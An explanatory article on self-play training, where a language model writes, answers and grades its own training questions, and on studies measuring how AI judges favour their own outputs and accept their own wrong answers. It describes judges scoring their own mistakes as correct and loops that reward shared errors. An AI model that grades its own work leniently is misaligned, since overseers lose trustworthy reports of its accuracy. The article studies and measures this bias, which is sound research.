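# Bias in language models that write and grade their own training questions and answers

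## How a model comes to write and grade its own training material

A language model produces text piece by piece, sampling each piece from probabilities it learned in training. Developers who want a model to reason better usually train it on questions that people wrote and answers that people checked, which are slow and expensive to produce. Since about 2022, researchers have therefore tried having the model write the questions, answer them, and judge which answers are correct. This is usually called self-play. It saves a great deal of human labour, but a model that is wrong about something may repeat the mistake in the question, the answer and the grade.

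In each pass through the loop, the model first acts as proposer and writes a question. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) gives an early example from a model asked for arithmetic problems: 563 + 247 − 189. In many systems a gate, meaning a filter on the generated questions, then decides whether the question enters the training set. Next the model acts as solver and answers the question several times, with different results because its sampling is random. Suppose that three of four attempts end in 621 and one in 611. A grading rule then determines the reward for each attempt. If the rule is agreement with the most common answer, 621 becomes the answer key, the answer that training treats as correct whether or not it is true. The three attempts that reached it receive a reward of 1 and the fourth receives 0. Training then adjusts the model's weights,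 the numbers that fix its probabilities, so that reasoning like that in the three rewarded attempts becomes more likely. In this case 621 is correct, but if three attempts had ended in 611, the same procedure would have reinforced the reasoning that led to the wrong answer.

Some systems add a judge, which is a model or role that scores questions or answers in words or numbers. A system can use one set of weights for all of these roles, with different instructions for each.

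### From a grade to a change in the model

The simplest way to learn from grades is fine-tuning on selected answers. The model samples many answers, the grader discards the bad ones, and the developers train the model to reproduce the rest word for word, as if human experts had written them. The discarded answers have no effect, so the model is not trained to avoid them. Then the new model samples again. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, traces this line of work back to STaR, a 2022 system that kept the chains of reasoning that ended in a correct answer.

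Preference training also uses the rejected answers, because it needs pairs of answers to the same question, one better and one worse. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, for instance, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) pair the highest- and lowest-scored of four answers and drop the pair if the scores tie. An algorithm such as direct preference optimization (DPO) then makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one, using an earlier copy of the model as the reference point. Because only the order of the two answers matters, training still favors the higher-scored answer when both are wrong.

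Reinforcement learning with group-relative rewards gives each answer a number and compares it with the other answers to the same question. For $N$ answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_N$, the best-known version, GRPO, computes an "advantage" for each:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of answers with a negative one. In the example above, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each 621 gets an advantage of about +0.58 and the 611 gets about −1.73. If all four attempts agree, every advantage is zero and the solver learns nothing from the question, which is one reason to want questions on which its attempts disagree.

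All of these methods amplify whatever the grading rule favoured. Whether the loop teaches truths or errors therefore depends on the rule.

### Four ways to grade

Of the grading methods, the written score relies most openly on the model's judgement. A judge reads the question and the answer and writes a score, often with a short justification. The judge can be the same model that wrote the answer.

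A model also grades its own material, less obviously, when the proposer writes an answer key along with the question and the solver earns its reward by matching the key. The comparison is mechanical and doesn't require the model to judge the solver's work. But the key is itself the model's answer, with whatever errors the model tends to make on questions of that kind.

The majority answer replaces the proposer's single attempt with a vote. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) sets out the procedure: sample several answers with the current model, group them by final result, take the largest group as the label, and give each answer 1 or 0 according to whether it matches. *SeRL* (2025) applies the same reward to questions that a model generated. Such an agreement reward rests on an old argument about juries, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states for language models.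 If each of $N$ answers (take $N$ odd) is independently correct with probability $p$, the chance that more than half are correct is

$$P = \sum_{k=\lceil N/2 \rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{k} p^k (1-p)^{N-k}$$

and it approaches 1 as $N$ grows, provided that $p$ exceeds one half. With $p = 0.6$, five votes are right about 68% of the time. With $p = 0.4$ the figure is 32%, and more votes make it worse. (Where the wrong answers scatter, the right one can win with less than half the votes; it only has to be the most common.) The catch is that $p$ belongs to a particular question. A solver that is right 80% of the time overall may be nearly certain to succeed on most questions and nearly certain to fail on the rest, and on the rest the vote confirms the error. So the majority answer involves the model's judgement as well, though no step ever asks for it. The vote measures which answer the model gives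 most often.

An outside check grounds the reward in something other than the model's own judgement. A computer runs a program, a proof checker tests a proof, or the developers compare the answer with one that a person has verified. In the scheme that *Survive or Collapse* (2026) formalises, the proposer writes a program and an input, a deterministic environment runs the program, and the output becomes the answer key, regardless of what the model believes the output to be. The model still chooses the questions, however, and in some mixed schemes it also writes the check. In *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, by Zhou, Levine and colleagues, a model writes a task together with the code that verifies a solution. A computer runs the code, but the model has decided what the code should test for.

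Chen, Wang and Qu rank grading signals from formal verifiers at the top to a model's unaided self-assessment at the bottom. They observe that demonstrated self-improvement is stronger where the signal ranks higher. In their account, self-training works for code and mathematics, where answers can be checked, and degrades elsewhere. They base this on a reading of the literature, which a single annotator sorted largely by keyword rules, and not on a controlled comparison.

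### How the parts came together

Before the two-role game was used with language models, a proposer set goals for a solver in navigation and control tasks, in work from 2017 and 2018 that *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) identifies as its origin. With language models, question writing came first. In *Self-Instruct* (2022), GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model, started from 175 human-written tasks and produced about 52,000 instructions with answers, which the researchers then used to fine-tune GPT-3 itself. Their filters checked length, forbidden keywords and overlap with earlier instructions, but not whether the answers were correct. When one of the researchers reviewed 200 samples by hand, 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the outputs were correct and acceptable. Training on this material still improved the model considerably, and improved it further once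 a stronger model had rewritten the outputs. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) had the model critique, revise and judge its own answers under a short list of written principles. Yuan and colleagues had the model score its own answers while it was still learning. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) had one model set and solve coding tasks, with a Python interpreter as the outside check.

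### Self-Questioning Language Models

Chen and colleagues wanted a training loop that needs no human data and also works when a code interpreter can't check the answers. A person supplies one prompt per topic, such as a request for algebra word problems with linear equations in up to two variables. The proposer, which writes the questions, and the solver, which answers them, share the same weights, and both learn through reinforcement learning.

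For arithmetic and algebra, the researchers chose not to have the proposer supply a solution with each question, though that would have been the straightforward design. They reasoned that the proposer and solver come from the same pretrained model and are equally prone to error, so there is no reason to trust the proposer's solution over the solver's. They base the choice of grading rule on the generator-verifier gap, the difference in difficulty between producing a correct solution and checking one. Checking a sum takes about as much work as doing it, while testing a program is often easier than writing it.

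Where the gap is small, they use the majority answer. The solver produces $N$ answers $y_1, \dots, y_N$ (four in the experiments), and each earns

$$R_{\text{solver}}(y_i) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y_i = y_{\text{majority}} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The proposer's reward depends on $m$, the number of answers that match the majority:

$$R_{\text{proposer}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } 1 < m < N \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

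A question earns the reward if two or three of the four answers match. If all four agree, it was too easy, and if all four differ, it was too hard. This rule comes from the paper's description of the experiments. The formula printed in the paper instead sets the lower limit at zero matches, which cannot happen because the majority answer always matches itself. Neither rule uses the true answer.

The four samples in the vote all come from one set of weights, and shared weights were the researchers' reason for not trusting the proposer's solution. The vote helps against mistakes that vary from one attempt to the next, but it is no better than the design the researchers rejected when the model makes the same mistake nearly every time.

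In programming, the proposer writes five unit tests with each problem, each consisting of an input and the output that a correct program should give. The solver's reward is the fraction of tests that its program passes, and the proposer earns 1 if that fraction is strictly between 0 and 1. The proposer writes the expected outputs itself, so programming relies on the kind of answer key that the researchers distrusted in arithmetic. If one of the five expected outputs is wrong, a correct program scores only 0.8, which earns the proposer its full reward.

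The main experiments used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba with about three billion parameters, and its Coder variant for programming. For arithmetic and algebra, the researchers also ran a control in which the reward depended only on whether the answer was in the required format.

| Test | Before training | Format reward only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit multiplication (4,096 problems) | 0.791 | 0.826 | 0.948 |
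| Linear equations (100 problems) | 0.440 | 0.553 | 0.600 |
| Codeforces programming (123 problems) | 0.320 | – | 0.391 |

The figures after training are each run's best test accuracy over 100 training steps, averaged over three runs. Training used no human-checked answers, but the researchers needed the labelled test set to find the best step. Reporting the best step also inflates the trained model's score, because the highest value in a fluctuating series is partly luck and the untrained model had no series to choose from. The format-only runs, whose reward ignored whether the answer was right, had the same advantage, so they are a fairer comparison. Majority-vote training scored about 12 points higher than format-only training in multiplication, though the format-only results varied widely there, and about 5 points higher in linear equations, which is five questions on a test of that size.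 The format-only runs achieved most of the gain in linear equations.

Training the proposer to ask better questions helped less than one might expect, at least in multiplication, where accuracy still reached 0.934 with the proposer frozen. In the other two tests, freezing the proposer lowered scores by four or five points.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in their system ensures that the generated questions are reasonable, safe, relevant or interesting. The proposer's reward depends only on the solver's success or its agreement with itself. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* suggests that this can matter in practice. In its longer runs, a reward based only on the solver's performance made the generated problems worse over time, which shorter experiments had not shown. A hundred steps may be too few to see the effect. Chen and colleagues propose prompting a language model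 to filter or score the questions, which would add a judge to the loop.

The other limit is that the model can keep converging on the same wrong answer. The researchers write that nothing can correct such an error without outside guidance, and they suggest mixing in existing labelled data. One of their printed samples shows what such an error might look like. At step 20 the proposer wrote 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111. The solver calculated 384 ÷ 104 as about 3.69, kept only the 3, and answered 235, where ordinary division gives about 235.69. The paper does not report the other attempts' answers to this question. If most of them also dropped the fraction, the loop rewarded the mistake and gave no reward to any attempt that kept the decimals.

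## Measuring whether a model is lenient with its own answers

A judge that reads the answer 235 in the last example might notice the missing fraction, whereas a majority vote only counts how often the answer occurs. How much this helps depends on how the judge treats wrong answers that the same model wrote. Researchers have mostly studied this by comparing a model's answers with those of other models. Their early measurements combined several things that matter for training in different ways.

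### Self-preference and leniency

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) describes self-preference as a model scoring its own text above text from others that human annotators consider equally good. When choosing between its own answer and an equally good one from elsewhere, a fair judge picks its own about half the time, and a judge's self-preference is how far its rate exceeds one half.

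Leniency concerns wrong answers only. It is the rate at which a judge accepts its own wrong answers, minus the rate at which it accepts comparable wrong answers by others:

$$L = P(\text{accept} \mid \text{own wrong answer}) - P(\text{accept} \mid \text{comparable wrong answer by another model})$$

To be comparable, the two wrong answers should at least respond to the same question, or to questions that are equally hard for the judge. Ideally they also contain the same mistake and are equally well written.

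A judge that accepts 40% of wrong answers regardless of who wrote them is lenient in general, but not especially toward its own answers, so $L$ is zero.

A judge can also be right to choose its own answers most of the time. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly, its opponent answers 50% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. The model alone is right on 45% of questions and the opponent alone on 5%. When exactly one of them is right, a perfect judge would therefore choose the model's answer nine times out of ten.

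Finally, some judges can't grade accurately. A judge that chooses at random will prefer its own wrong answer to a correct one half the time, which looks like serious bias unless someone also checks how often it prefers other models' wrong answers to correct ones. The same judge would show no self-preference on equally good answers, so a self-preference score of zero doesn't mean that a judge grades accurately.

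### Why the difficulty of the questions matters

The most important confound is that a model's wrong answers are concentrated on the questions it finds hard, which it also grades badly. Suppose a judge accepts 50% of wrong answers on questions it cannot solve and 10% on questions it can, whoever wrote them, so it doesn't favour its own. Of its own 100 wrong answers, 80 are on questions it cannot solve and 20 are slips on questions it usually gets right. Another model has different weaknesses, so only 40 of that model's 100 wrong answers are on questions the judge cannot solve. The judge would then accept 42 of its own wrong answers and 26 of the other model's, on average, despite treating both models the same way.

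| Author of the 100 wrong answers | Accepted on questions the judge cannot solve | Accepted on questions the judge can solve | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge itself | 50% of 80 = 40 | 10% of 20 = 2 | 42 |
| Another model | 50% of 40 = 20 | 10% of 60 = 6 | 26 |

The judge accepts 16 more of its own wrong answers per 100, although it treats every answer to a given question alike. The gap is the difference in question mix times the difference in acceptance rates: $(0.8 - 0.4) \times (0.5 - 0.1) = 0.16$.

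More generally, let $h_k$ be the share of an author's wrong answers that fall on questions of difficulty $k$, and $a_k$ the judge's acceptance rate there. The raw gap then splits into two sums:

$$\text{gap} = \underbrace{\sum_k h_k^{\text{own}}\left(a_k^{\text{own}} - a_k^{\text{other}}\right)}_{\text{leniency}} + \underbrace{\sum_k \left(h_k^{\text{own}} - h_k^{\text{other}}\right) a_k^{\text{other}}}_{\text{harder questions}}$$

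If the judge did favour itself, and accepted 60% of its own wrong answers on the questions it cannot solve, it would accept 50 of its 100 wrong answers instead of 42. The raw gap would be 24 points, three times the true leniency, because only 8 points would come from leniency and the other 16 would still come from the questions.

### Early reports and the problem of real quality

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave one of the first reports of the effect in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, calling it "self-enhancement bias", a term from social psychology. They compared the win rates that human judges and several language-model judges gave six models. GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than the human judges did, and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The researchers wrote that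 they could not determine whether the bias existed, because their data was limited and the differences were small. Later papers often cite the result with less caution.

It is hard to measure whether a model is lenient with its own open-ended chat answers, because there is no agreed fact about which answer is better. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used "gold judgments" from other models as a neutral standard. The alternative is to use questions with answers that a computer can check.

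Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, took the second route. They tested eleven judges with 3 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. The questions came from MATH500 (500 mathematics problems), MMLU (a multiple-choice test of factual knowledge, from which they sampled 1,000 questions) and MBPP+ (Python exercises). Each judge answered the questions itself and then compared its answers with those of the same seven opponents, which ranged from a Llama model with one billion parameters to GPT-4o. The judge did not see which model had written each answer. It could choose either answer or declare a tie, and it saw every pair in both orders, since the order of the answers affects many judges' choices. If it preferred a different answer in each order, the researchers recorded a tie.

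They then looked at questions where exactly one of the two answers was correct, and calculated two percentages. The first, which they call legitimate self-preference, is how often the judge's own answer was correct when the judge chose it. The second, harmful self-preference, is how often the judge chose its own answer when that answer was wrong.

Models that answered more accurately also judged more accurately, with a correlation of 0.80 in mathematics, 0.71 on MMLU and 0.90 in programming. In mathematics, about 97% of Qwen2.5-72B's choices in its own favour were legitimate. But when its answer was wrong and its opponent's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time.

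A judge can be right in most of the choices it makes in its own favour and still choose most of its own wrong answers over correct ones. For example, there might be 300 questions on which only the judge is right and 10 on which only its opponent is. If the judge chooses its own answer on 290 of the 300 and on 9 of the 10, then 97% of the choices in its own favour are correct, but it has also chosen its own answer in 90% of the cases where only the opponent was right. Someone who wants to rank models may care mostly about the 97%, but the 90% is more worrying for a training loop, because in those cases the judge rejected a correct answer.

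Chen, Wei and colleagues conclude that stronger models show more harmful self-preference when they err, but their results support this less consistently than the summary suggests. On MMLU, the rate of harmful self-preference rises with model size in both the Qwen2.5 and Llama families. In mathematics, it rises from 58% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 86% for the largest, but Llama models of every size stay between 29% and 39%, well below even the smallest Qwen2.5 model.

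The 86% is also less reliable than it looks. It is the unweighted average of the rates against seven opponents, which were 53% against GPT-4o, 50% against Mistral-Small and 100% against each of the other five. Weak opponents seldom solve a problem that Qwen2.5-72B misses, so the five 100% rates probably come from a handful of questions. Some of the published tables also contradict each other under the paper's definitions. For Qwen2.5-3B against Mistral-7B in mathematics, one table lists every choice in the judge's own favour as legitimate, while another gives a harmful rate of 71%. It would be unwise to rely on comparisons between the percentages.

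A more basic problem is that the harmful rate has no baseline. It measures how often a judge chose its own wrong answer over a correct one, but not how often the judge would have chosen another model's wrong answer to the same question.

### How much survives a better baseline

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, supplied the missing comparison. They begin with a question that the judge got wrong and a reference model got right, and record the probability that the judge votes for its own answer over the reference. Then they find other models that also got this question wrong, put one of those wrong answers in place of the judge's, and ask the judge again. The reference answer and the question stay the same. The excess preference for its own answer on question $x$ is

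$$e(x) = v_{\text{own}}(x) - v_{\text{other}}(x)$$

where $v_{\text{own}}$ is the probability of a vote for the judge's own wrong answer and $v_{\text{other}}$ the probability of a vote for the other model's wrong answer. If several other models failed the question, the researchers average over them. The mean of $e(x)$ over all such questions is leniency as defined above, with a vote for the wrong answer in the role of acceptance. Question difficulty drops out because both halves of the subtraction use the same question.

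The researchers applied this to four earlier experiments, including the one by Chen, Wei and colleagues, using 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 comparisons. Votes for other models' wrong answers accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the earlier methods would have measured. About half of the judge-dataset combinations no longer showed a statistically significant self-preference, and 44% showed none or a negative one.

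The table gives a few of their results to show how much they vary. The second column is the judge's average probability of voting for its own wrong answer, and the third is how much higher this is than its probability of voting for other models' wrong answers.

| Judge and test | Vote for own wrong answer | Excess over others' wrong answers | Wrong answers tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH500 | 54.1% | +20.0 points | 20 |
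| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH500 | 21.4% | −3.8 points | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH500 | 48.1% | −1.5 points | 71 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU | 65.4% | +23.3 points | 58 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU | 62.0% | +19.3 points | 50 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 18.7% | −12.6 points | 210 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reading comprehension | 30.0% | −6.5 points | 2,259 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 points | 104 |

In mathematics, Qwen2.5-3B votes for its own wrong answers 48% of the time, but it votes for other models' wrong answers about as often. Its 48% is therefore mostly a sign that it can't tell right from wrong answers on these problems, rather than that it favors its own. Qwen2.5-72B votes for its own wrong answers 54% of the time, compared with roughly 34% for other models' wrong answers to the same questions. That gap is too large to attribute to chance, though it is based on only 20 wrong answers.

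The correction also changes which judges look worst. In programming, Qwen2.5-72B had one of the lower raw rates among the eleven judges, at 25.8%, but the largest excess after the correction, at 10.3 points.

The 89.6% is an average that includes judges with a negative excess, so it doesn't mean that nine tenths of each judge's apparent bias was spurious. Counting significant results is also misleading, because significance depends on the number of wrong answers as well as the size of the effect. Qwen2.5-7B had an excess of 9.4 points in mathematics but narrowly missed significance with 29 wrong answers, while Llama-3.1-8B reached significance in programming with an excess of one point.

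The main analysis required only that both answers were wrong. Two models can fail a question for different reasons, and a judge may vote for its own answer because it would reach the same conclusion again, regardless of who wrote the answer. To test this, Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only wrong answers with the same final result as the judge's, so that only the reasoning differed. Averaged over mathematics, MMLU and programming, the excess was 13.5 points for Llama-3.3-70B, 11.8 for Qwen2.5-32B and 7.9 for Qwen2.5-72B, with standard errors of about 2.5 points. Agreement on the final answer therefore does not explain the excess for these judges.

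Plausibility might explain the excess. A strong model's wrong answers are probably better argued than a weak model's, and a judge could vote for them for that reason. When the researchers used only the two other models closest to the judge in overall accuracy, the excess fell to 2.1 points for Llama-3.3-70B and 3.9 for Qwen2.5-32B, both about the size of their standard errors or smaller. For Qwen2.5-72B it stayed at 7.9, about twice its standard error. The researchers regard these checks as consistent with their main result. The checks do fit the finding that most apparent self-preference comes from poor grading, but they leave it rather unclear whether the larger judges favour their own answers as such or are persuaded by plausible mistakes, which their own answers tend to contain.

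On tasks without a checkable answer, such as translation and following instructions, the researchers had to rely on other language models to decide which answer was worse. More of the judges' excess leniency toward their own answers remained on these tasks, but mistakes by the other models could contribute to it.

### Whether reasoning first helps

Both groups also tested whether a judge does better if it reasons before giving a verdict. In the main experiments by Chen, Wei and colleagues, the judge had to give its verdict immediately, as a single letter. When it could first reason step by step, the harmful rate in mathematics fell from 57% to 19% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 34% to 21% for Llama-3.3-70B. Versions of these models with further training in long reasoning had even lower rates, 17% and 18%, but they were different models judging different answers.

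The benefit of reasoning is less clear once one subtracts the votes for other models' errors. In mathematics, Roytburg and colleagues measured an excess of 9.4 points for Qwen2.5-7B without reasoning and 18.9 with it. On MMLU, the same judge had an excess of 10.3 points without reasoning and a deficit of 4.8 with it. The sets of wrong answers differed in size between the two conditions, so reasoning may not account for all of the change. Reasoning often seems to help a judge recognize the correct answer, but it doesn't seem to reliably make the judge treat its own mistakes and other models' mistakes alike.

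### Twenty newer models on equally good answers

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, measured self-preference rather than leniency, in more recent models. Twenty models each answered 100 open-ended requests. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10 on five qualities, such as accuracy and clarity. The researchers treated two answers to the same request as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking both explained how to clean a showerhead with a bag of vinegar, and their answers averaged 9.25 and 9.375.

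Each of the twenty models then judged pairs of equally good answers in both orders, and a choice counted only if the judge made it both times. The researchers calculated how often each judge chose its own answer and subtracted a baseline, which came from pairs written by two other models. For the baseline, they picked one answer from each pair in advance and counted how often the judge chose it in both orders. A judge whose choices never changed with the order would have a baseline of about one half.

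LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, firmly chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%. Its self-preference of 0.31 was the highest of the twenty models. At the other end, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer in 19% of pairs, against a baseline of 42%, so it preferred other models' answers to equally good ones of its own. Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others, and three showed no significant preference.

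Llama-3.2-3B, one of those three, shows why a score near zero can be uninformative. It firmly chose its own answer in 0.7% of pairs and the target in 0.7% of baseline pairs, so its verdict almost always changed with the order of the answers. To identify such judges, the researchers gave each model 100 pairs in which one answer was better by at least 2.5 points. Llama-3.2-3B picked the better answer 51 times, about as often as it would have by guessing.

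Thirteen of the twenty models picked the better answer at least 80 times out of 100. Of these, six favoured themselves by more than 0.08, four favoured others by more than 0.08, and three stayed in between. So a model's ability to recognize a clearly better answer was a poor guide to how fairly it judged equally good ones, as was the average quality of its own answers. For example, two versions of DeepSeek's V3 model both picked the better answer 82 times, but the earlier version had a self-preference of 0.02 and the later one 0.23.

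These scores depend heavily on the two models used to decide which answers were equally good. When GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the same answer, their scores differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the margin for calling two answers equal. In a sample of pairs chosen to be difficult, three human experts agreed with the classification as equal or unequal in about 80% of cases. Random scoring errors largely even out over the thousand or more pairs that each judge was given, but errors that both scoring models share do not. If both models undervalued something that LongCat does well, the method would record a bias even though LongCat was right to choose its own answers.

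The baseline doesn't remove the effect of the judge's stylistic preferences either, although the researchers intend it to. A judge that favors a style it also writes in will choose its own answers more often than the average answer by another model. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) found in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* that judges give higher ratings to text that is more predictable to them, whether or not they wrote it. Such a preference fits the definition of self-preference, but the judge needn't recognize the text as its own.

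More capable models give fewer wrong answers, but in these studies they don't reliably accept a smaller share of their own wrong answers as correct. Some of the strongest judges accept a larger share.

### When the judge sees only its own answers

In many training loops, the judge scores several answers that its own model wrote to the same question, and training compares those scores with each other. Suppose that the judge recognizes all of these answers as its own and favouritism adds the same bonus $b$ to each score. The bonus has no effect with group-relative rewards, because it raises the mean reward by $b$ and leaves the spread unchanged. It also has no effect on preference training, because the order of the scores stays the same. A uniform bonus still does harm if the loop keeps every answer above a fixed score, or if answers from other models compete with the judge's own.

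A training loop can therefore learn errors even when its judge is impartial. The judge in the worked example showed no favouritism, but it accepted 42 of the model's 100 wrong answers, and 40 of those were on questions the model cannot solve, where there are few correct answers to counter them. Subtracting the acceptance rate for another model's mistakes is the right way to measure favouritism, but it leaves out most of the accepted errors, and the loop trains on all of them. For Qwen2.5-72B in mathematics, favouritism accounts for the excess of 20 points, but the full 54% acceptance rate for its own mistakes is closer to the rate at which its wrong answers would enter training.

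These experiments still differ from a training loop, because they compare a model's wrong answer with a correct answer by someone else. In a loop, the same model would have written both. That could make the judge's task easier, since neither answer would have the advantage of a familiar style, or harder, if the model usually gives the wrong answer and only occasionally the right one. Researchers could test this by sampling many answers to each question from one model, checking them against a reliable answer key, and recording how often the judge accepts each particular wrong answer and how often it accepts the right one.

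The average rate at which a judge accepts wrong answers isn't enough to measure leniency, because it doesn't show which mistakes the judge accepts. A judge that accepts 10% of wrong answers may accept about one in ten of every kind of mistake, in which case correct answers will still usually score higher. It may instead accept one kind of mistake every time and reject all the others, in which case training will reward that mistake whenever the model makes it.

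## Why a model misses or excuses its own mistakes

The reason a judge accepts mistakes affects whether it accepts a few of every kind or one kind every time. Researchers have proposed several causes, involving the model's knowledge, the wording of the answer, and the author the judge attributes it to. These usually occur together, so the more informative experiments try to change one without changing the others.

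### The same false belief answers and grades

Suppose a model has learned that Mercury is the hottest planet because it is the closest to the Sun. (The hottest is Venus, whose thick atmosphere traps heat.) As solver, the model answers "Mercury" nine times out of ten. As judge, it must work out the answer itself, and because it uses the same weights, it again arrives at Mercury about nine times out of ten. It therefore usually approves the wrong answer, and usually rejects the right one on the rare occasions when an attempt says "Venus". A blind spot is a kind of error, like this one, that the model makes and then, as judge, accepts at least as readily as the truth.

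A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, discussing *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, suggested that self-preference arises because asking a model to evaluate an answer implicitly asks it to answer the question again. Two runs of one model, the commenter reasoned, agree more often than two different models do. The commenter also expected one person's answers on two occasions to agree more often than two different people's answers.

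How much a second reading adds depends on how the errors are spread over the questions. Assume that the judge simply answers the question afresh and accepts whatever matches. If $q$ is the chance that the model gives a particular wrong answer to a question, it gives that answer and then approves it with probability $q^2$. With one such wrong answer per question, the share of errors that the judge accepts is

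$$\frac{E[q^2]}{E[q]}$$

where $E$ is the average over questions. A model with a 10% chance of error on each of 100 questions would accept 10% of its errors. Now suppose that ten of the questions are like the one about Mercury, with $q = 0.9$, and that the model makes on average one slip over the other 90. It still makes ten errors per 100 questions, but it accepts 81% of them. The second reading catches almost every slip and only one in ten of the errors that come from a false belief.

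Actual judges can do better than this, because an answer often comes with an argument. A judge that reads "Venus, because its atmosphere traps heat" may use a fact that it did not use when it answered the question on its own.

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) took mathematical and factual errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented each one to the model as if a user had written it. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of these errors, so they evidently had the knowledge to catch at least that many. Most of the remaining errors may come from missing or false knowledge, as in the Mercury example, but the experiment can't show this, because a model may also have the right knowledge and fail to check what a user tells it.

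False beliefs also can't explain why some of the larger judges that Roytburg and colleagues tested were more lenient with their own wrong answers than with other answers that reached the same conclusion.

### Text that the judge finds predictable

A judge may also prefer an answer because it is worded the way the judge would have worded it. The usual measure of this is perplexity. For a text of $n$ pieces $t_1, \dots, t_n$, to which the model assigns probabilities in turn,

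$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})\right)$$

If the model gave every piece of a text a probability of one half, the perplexity would be 2, and if it gave every piece one tenth, it would be 10. A model's own text tends to have low perplexity for that model because the model chose pieces to which it gave a high probability.

In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri tested models as judges on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. GPT-4 agreed with the voters 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred its opponent's. To see whether perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model, could explain such differences, the researchers grouped pairs of answers by their difference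 in perplexity and compared the judges' choices with the voters' in each group. Four of the six judges in this test favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. When the difference in perplexity was similar, these four treated their own answers and other models' answers about equally.

However, the researchers had to leave GPT-4 out of this test because they couldn't obtain the probabilities it assigned to the text. It is therefore unknown whether perplexity explains GPT-4's self-preference, which was the strongest among the eight judges they measured. They later added Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, which also favoured predictable text more than people did, but the dataset contained no answers by those models, so the researchers couldn't compare how they judged their own text and others'. One of the four judges, oasst-pythia-12b, favoured predictable text but slightly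 undervalued its own answers relative to the human votes, so favouring predictable text evidently doesn't always produce self-preference.

This cause is also hard to separate from a factual error the model has learned. A model that has learned that Mercury is the hottest planet will assign "Mercury" a higher probability than "Venus" when asked which planet is hottest, so low perplexity can reflect the claim as well as the wording. Grouping existing answers by perplexity doesn't distinguish the two. A better test would keep the claim fixed and vary only the phrasing.

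Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested newer models on tasks where the judge checks an answer against a list of criteria. For each of nine judges, they divided the outputs into quarters by perplexity. Within the most predictable quarter, self-preference measured 1.48 on programming problems and 1.03 on health questions, where 1 means none. Perplexity therefore did not seem to explain all of the self-preference on programming problems, while on health questions little self-preference remained. But a quarter is a broad group, and a judge's own text may be more predictable than the rest even within it. Self-preference also grew with output length on both tasks, which the researchers consider consistent with longer outputs being harder to evaluate.

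### Recognizing its own text

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng asked in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* whether a model used as a judge prefers its own text because it recognizes that text. By recognition they mean only that the model can pick out its own text, and they don't claim that it has a concept of itself.

In one study, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a small Llama 2 model summarized news articles. Each model then had to pick out its own summary from a pair about the same article. In a separate request, it chose the better of the two. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. Llama 2 could tell its summaries from those written by people, but not from those written by the GPT models.

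The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to identify their own summaries, using examples from 500 articles, and accuracy rose above 90%. The training had not included questions about which summary was better. When the researchers asked the trained models that question, the versions that were better at recognizing their own summaries also preferred them more strongly. The relationship was roughly linear, and it held when the researchers trained the models on one collection of articles and tested them on another.

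The researchers tested two other possible explanations for this correlation. The first was that the trained models wrote better summaries and were right to prefer them. However, after excluding a few training runs that ruined the model's writing, the judges slightly preferred the original models' summaries. The second was that any fine-tuning would have the same effect. To test this, the researchers trained other versions to choose the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one, or to answer "1" every time or at random. Recognition and preference followed the same linear relationship in these versions.

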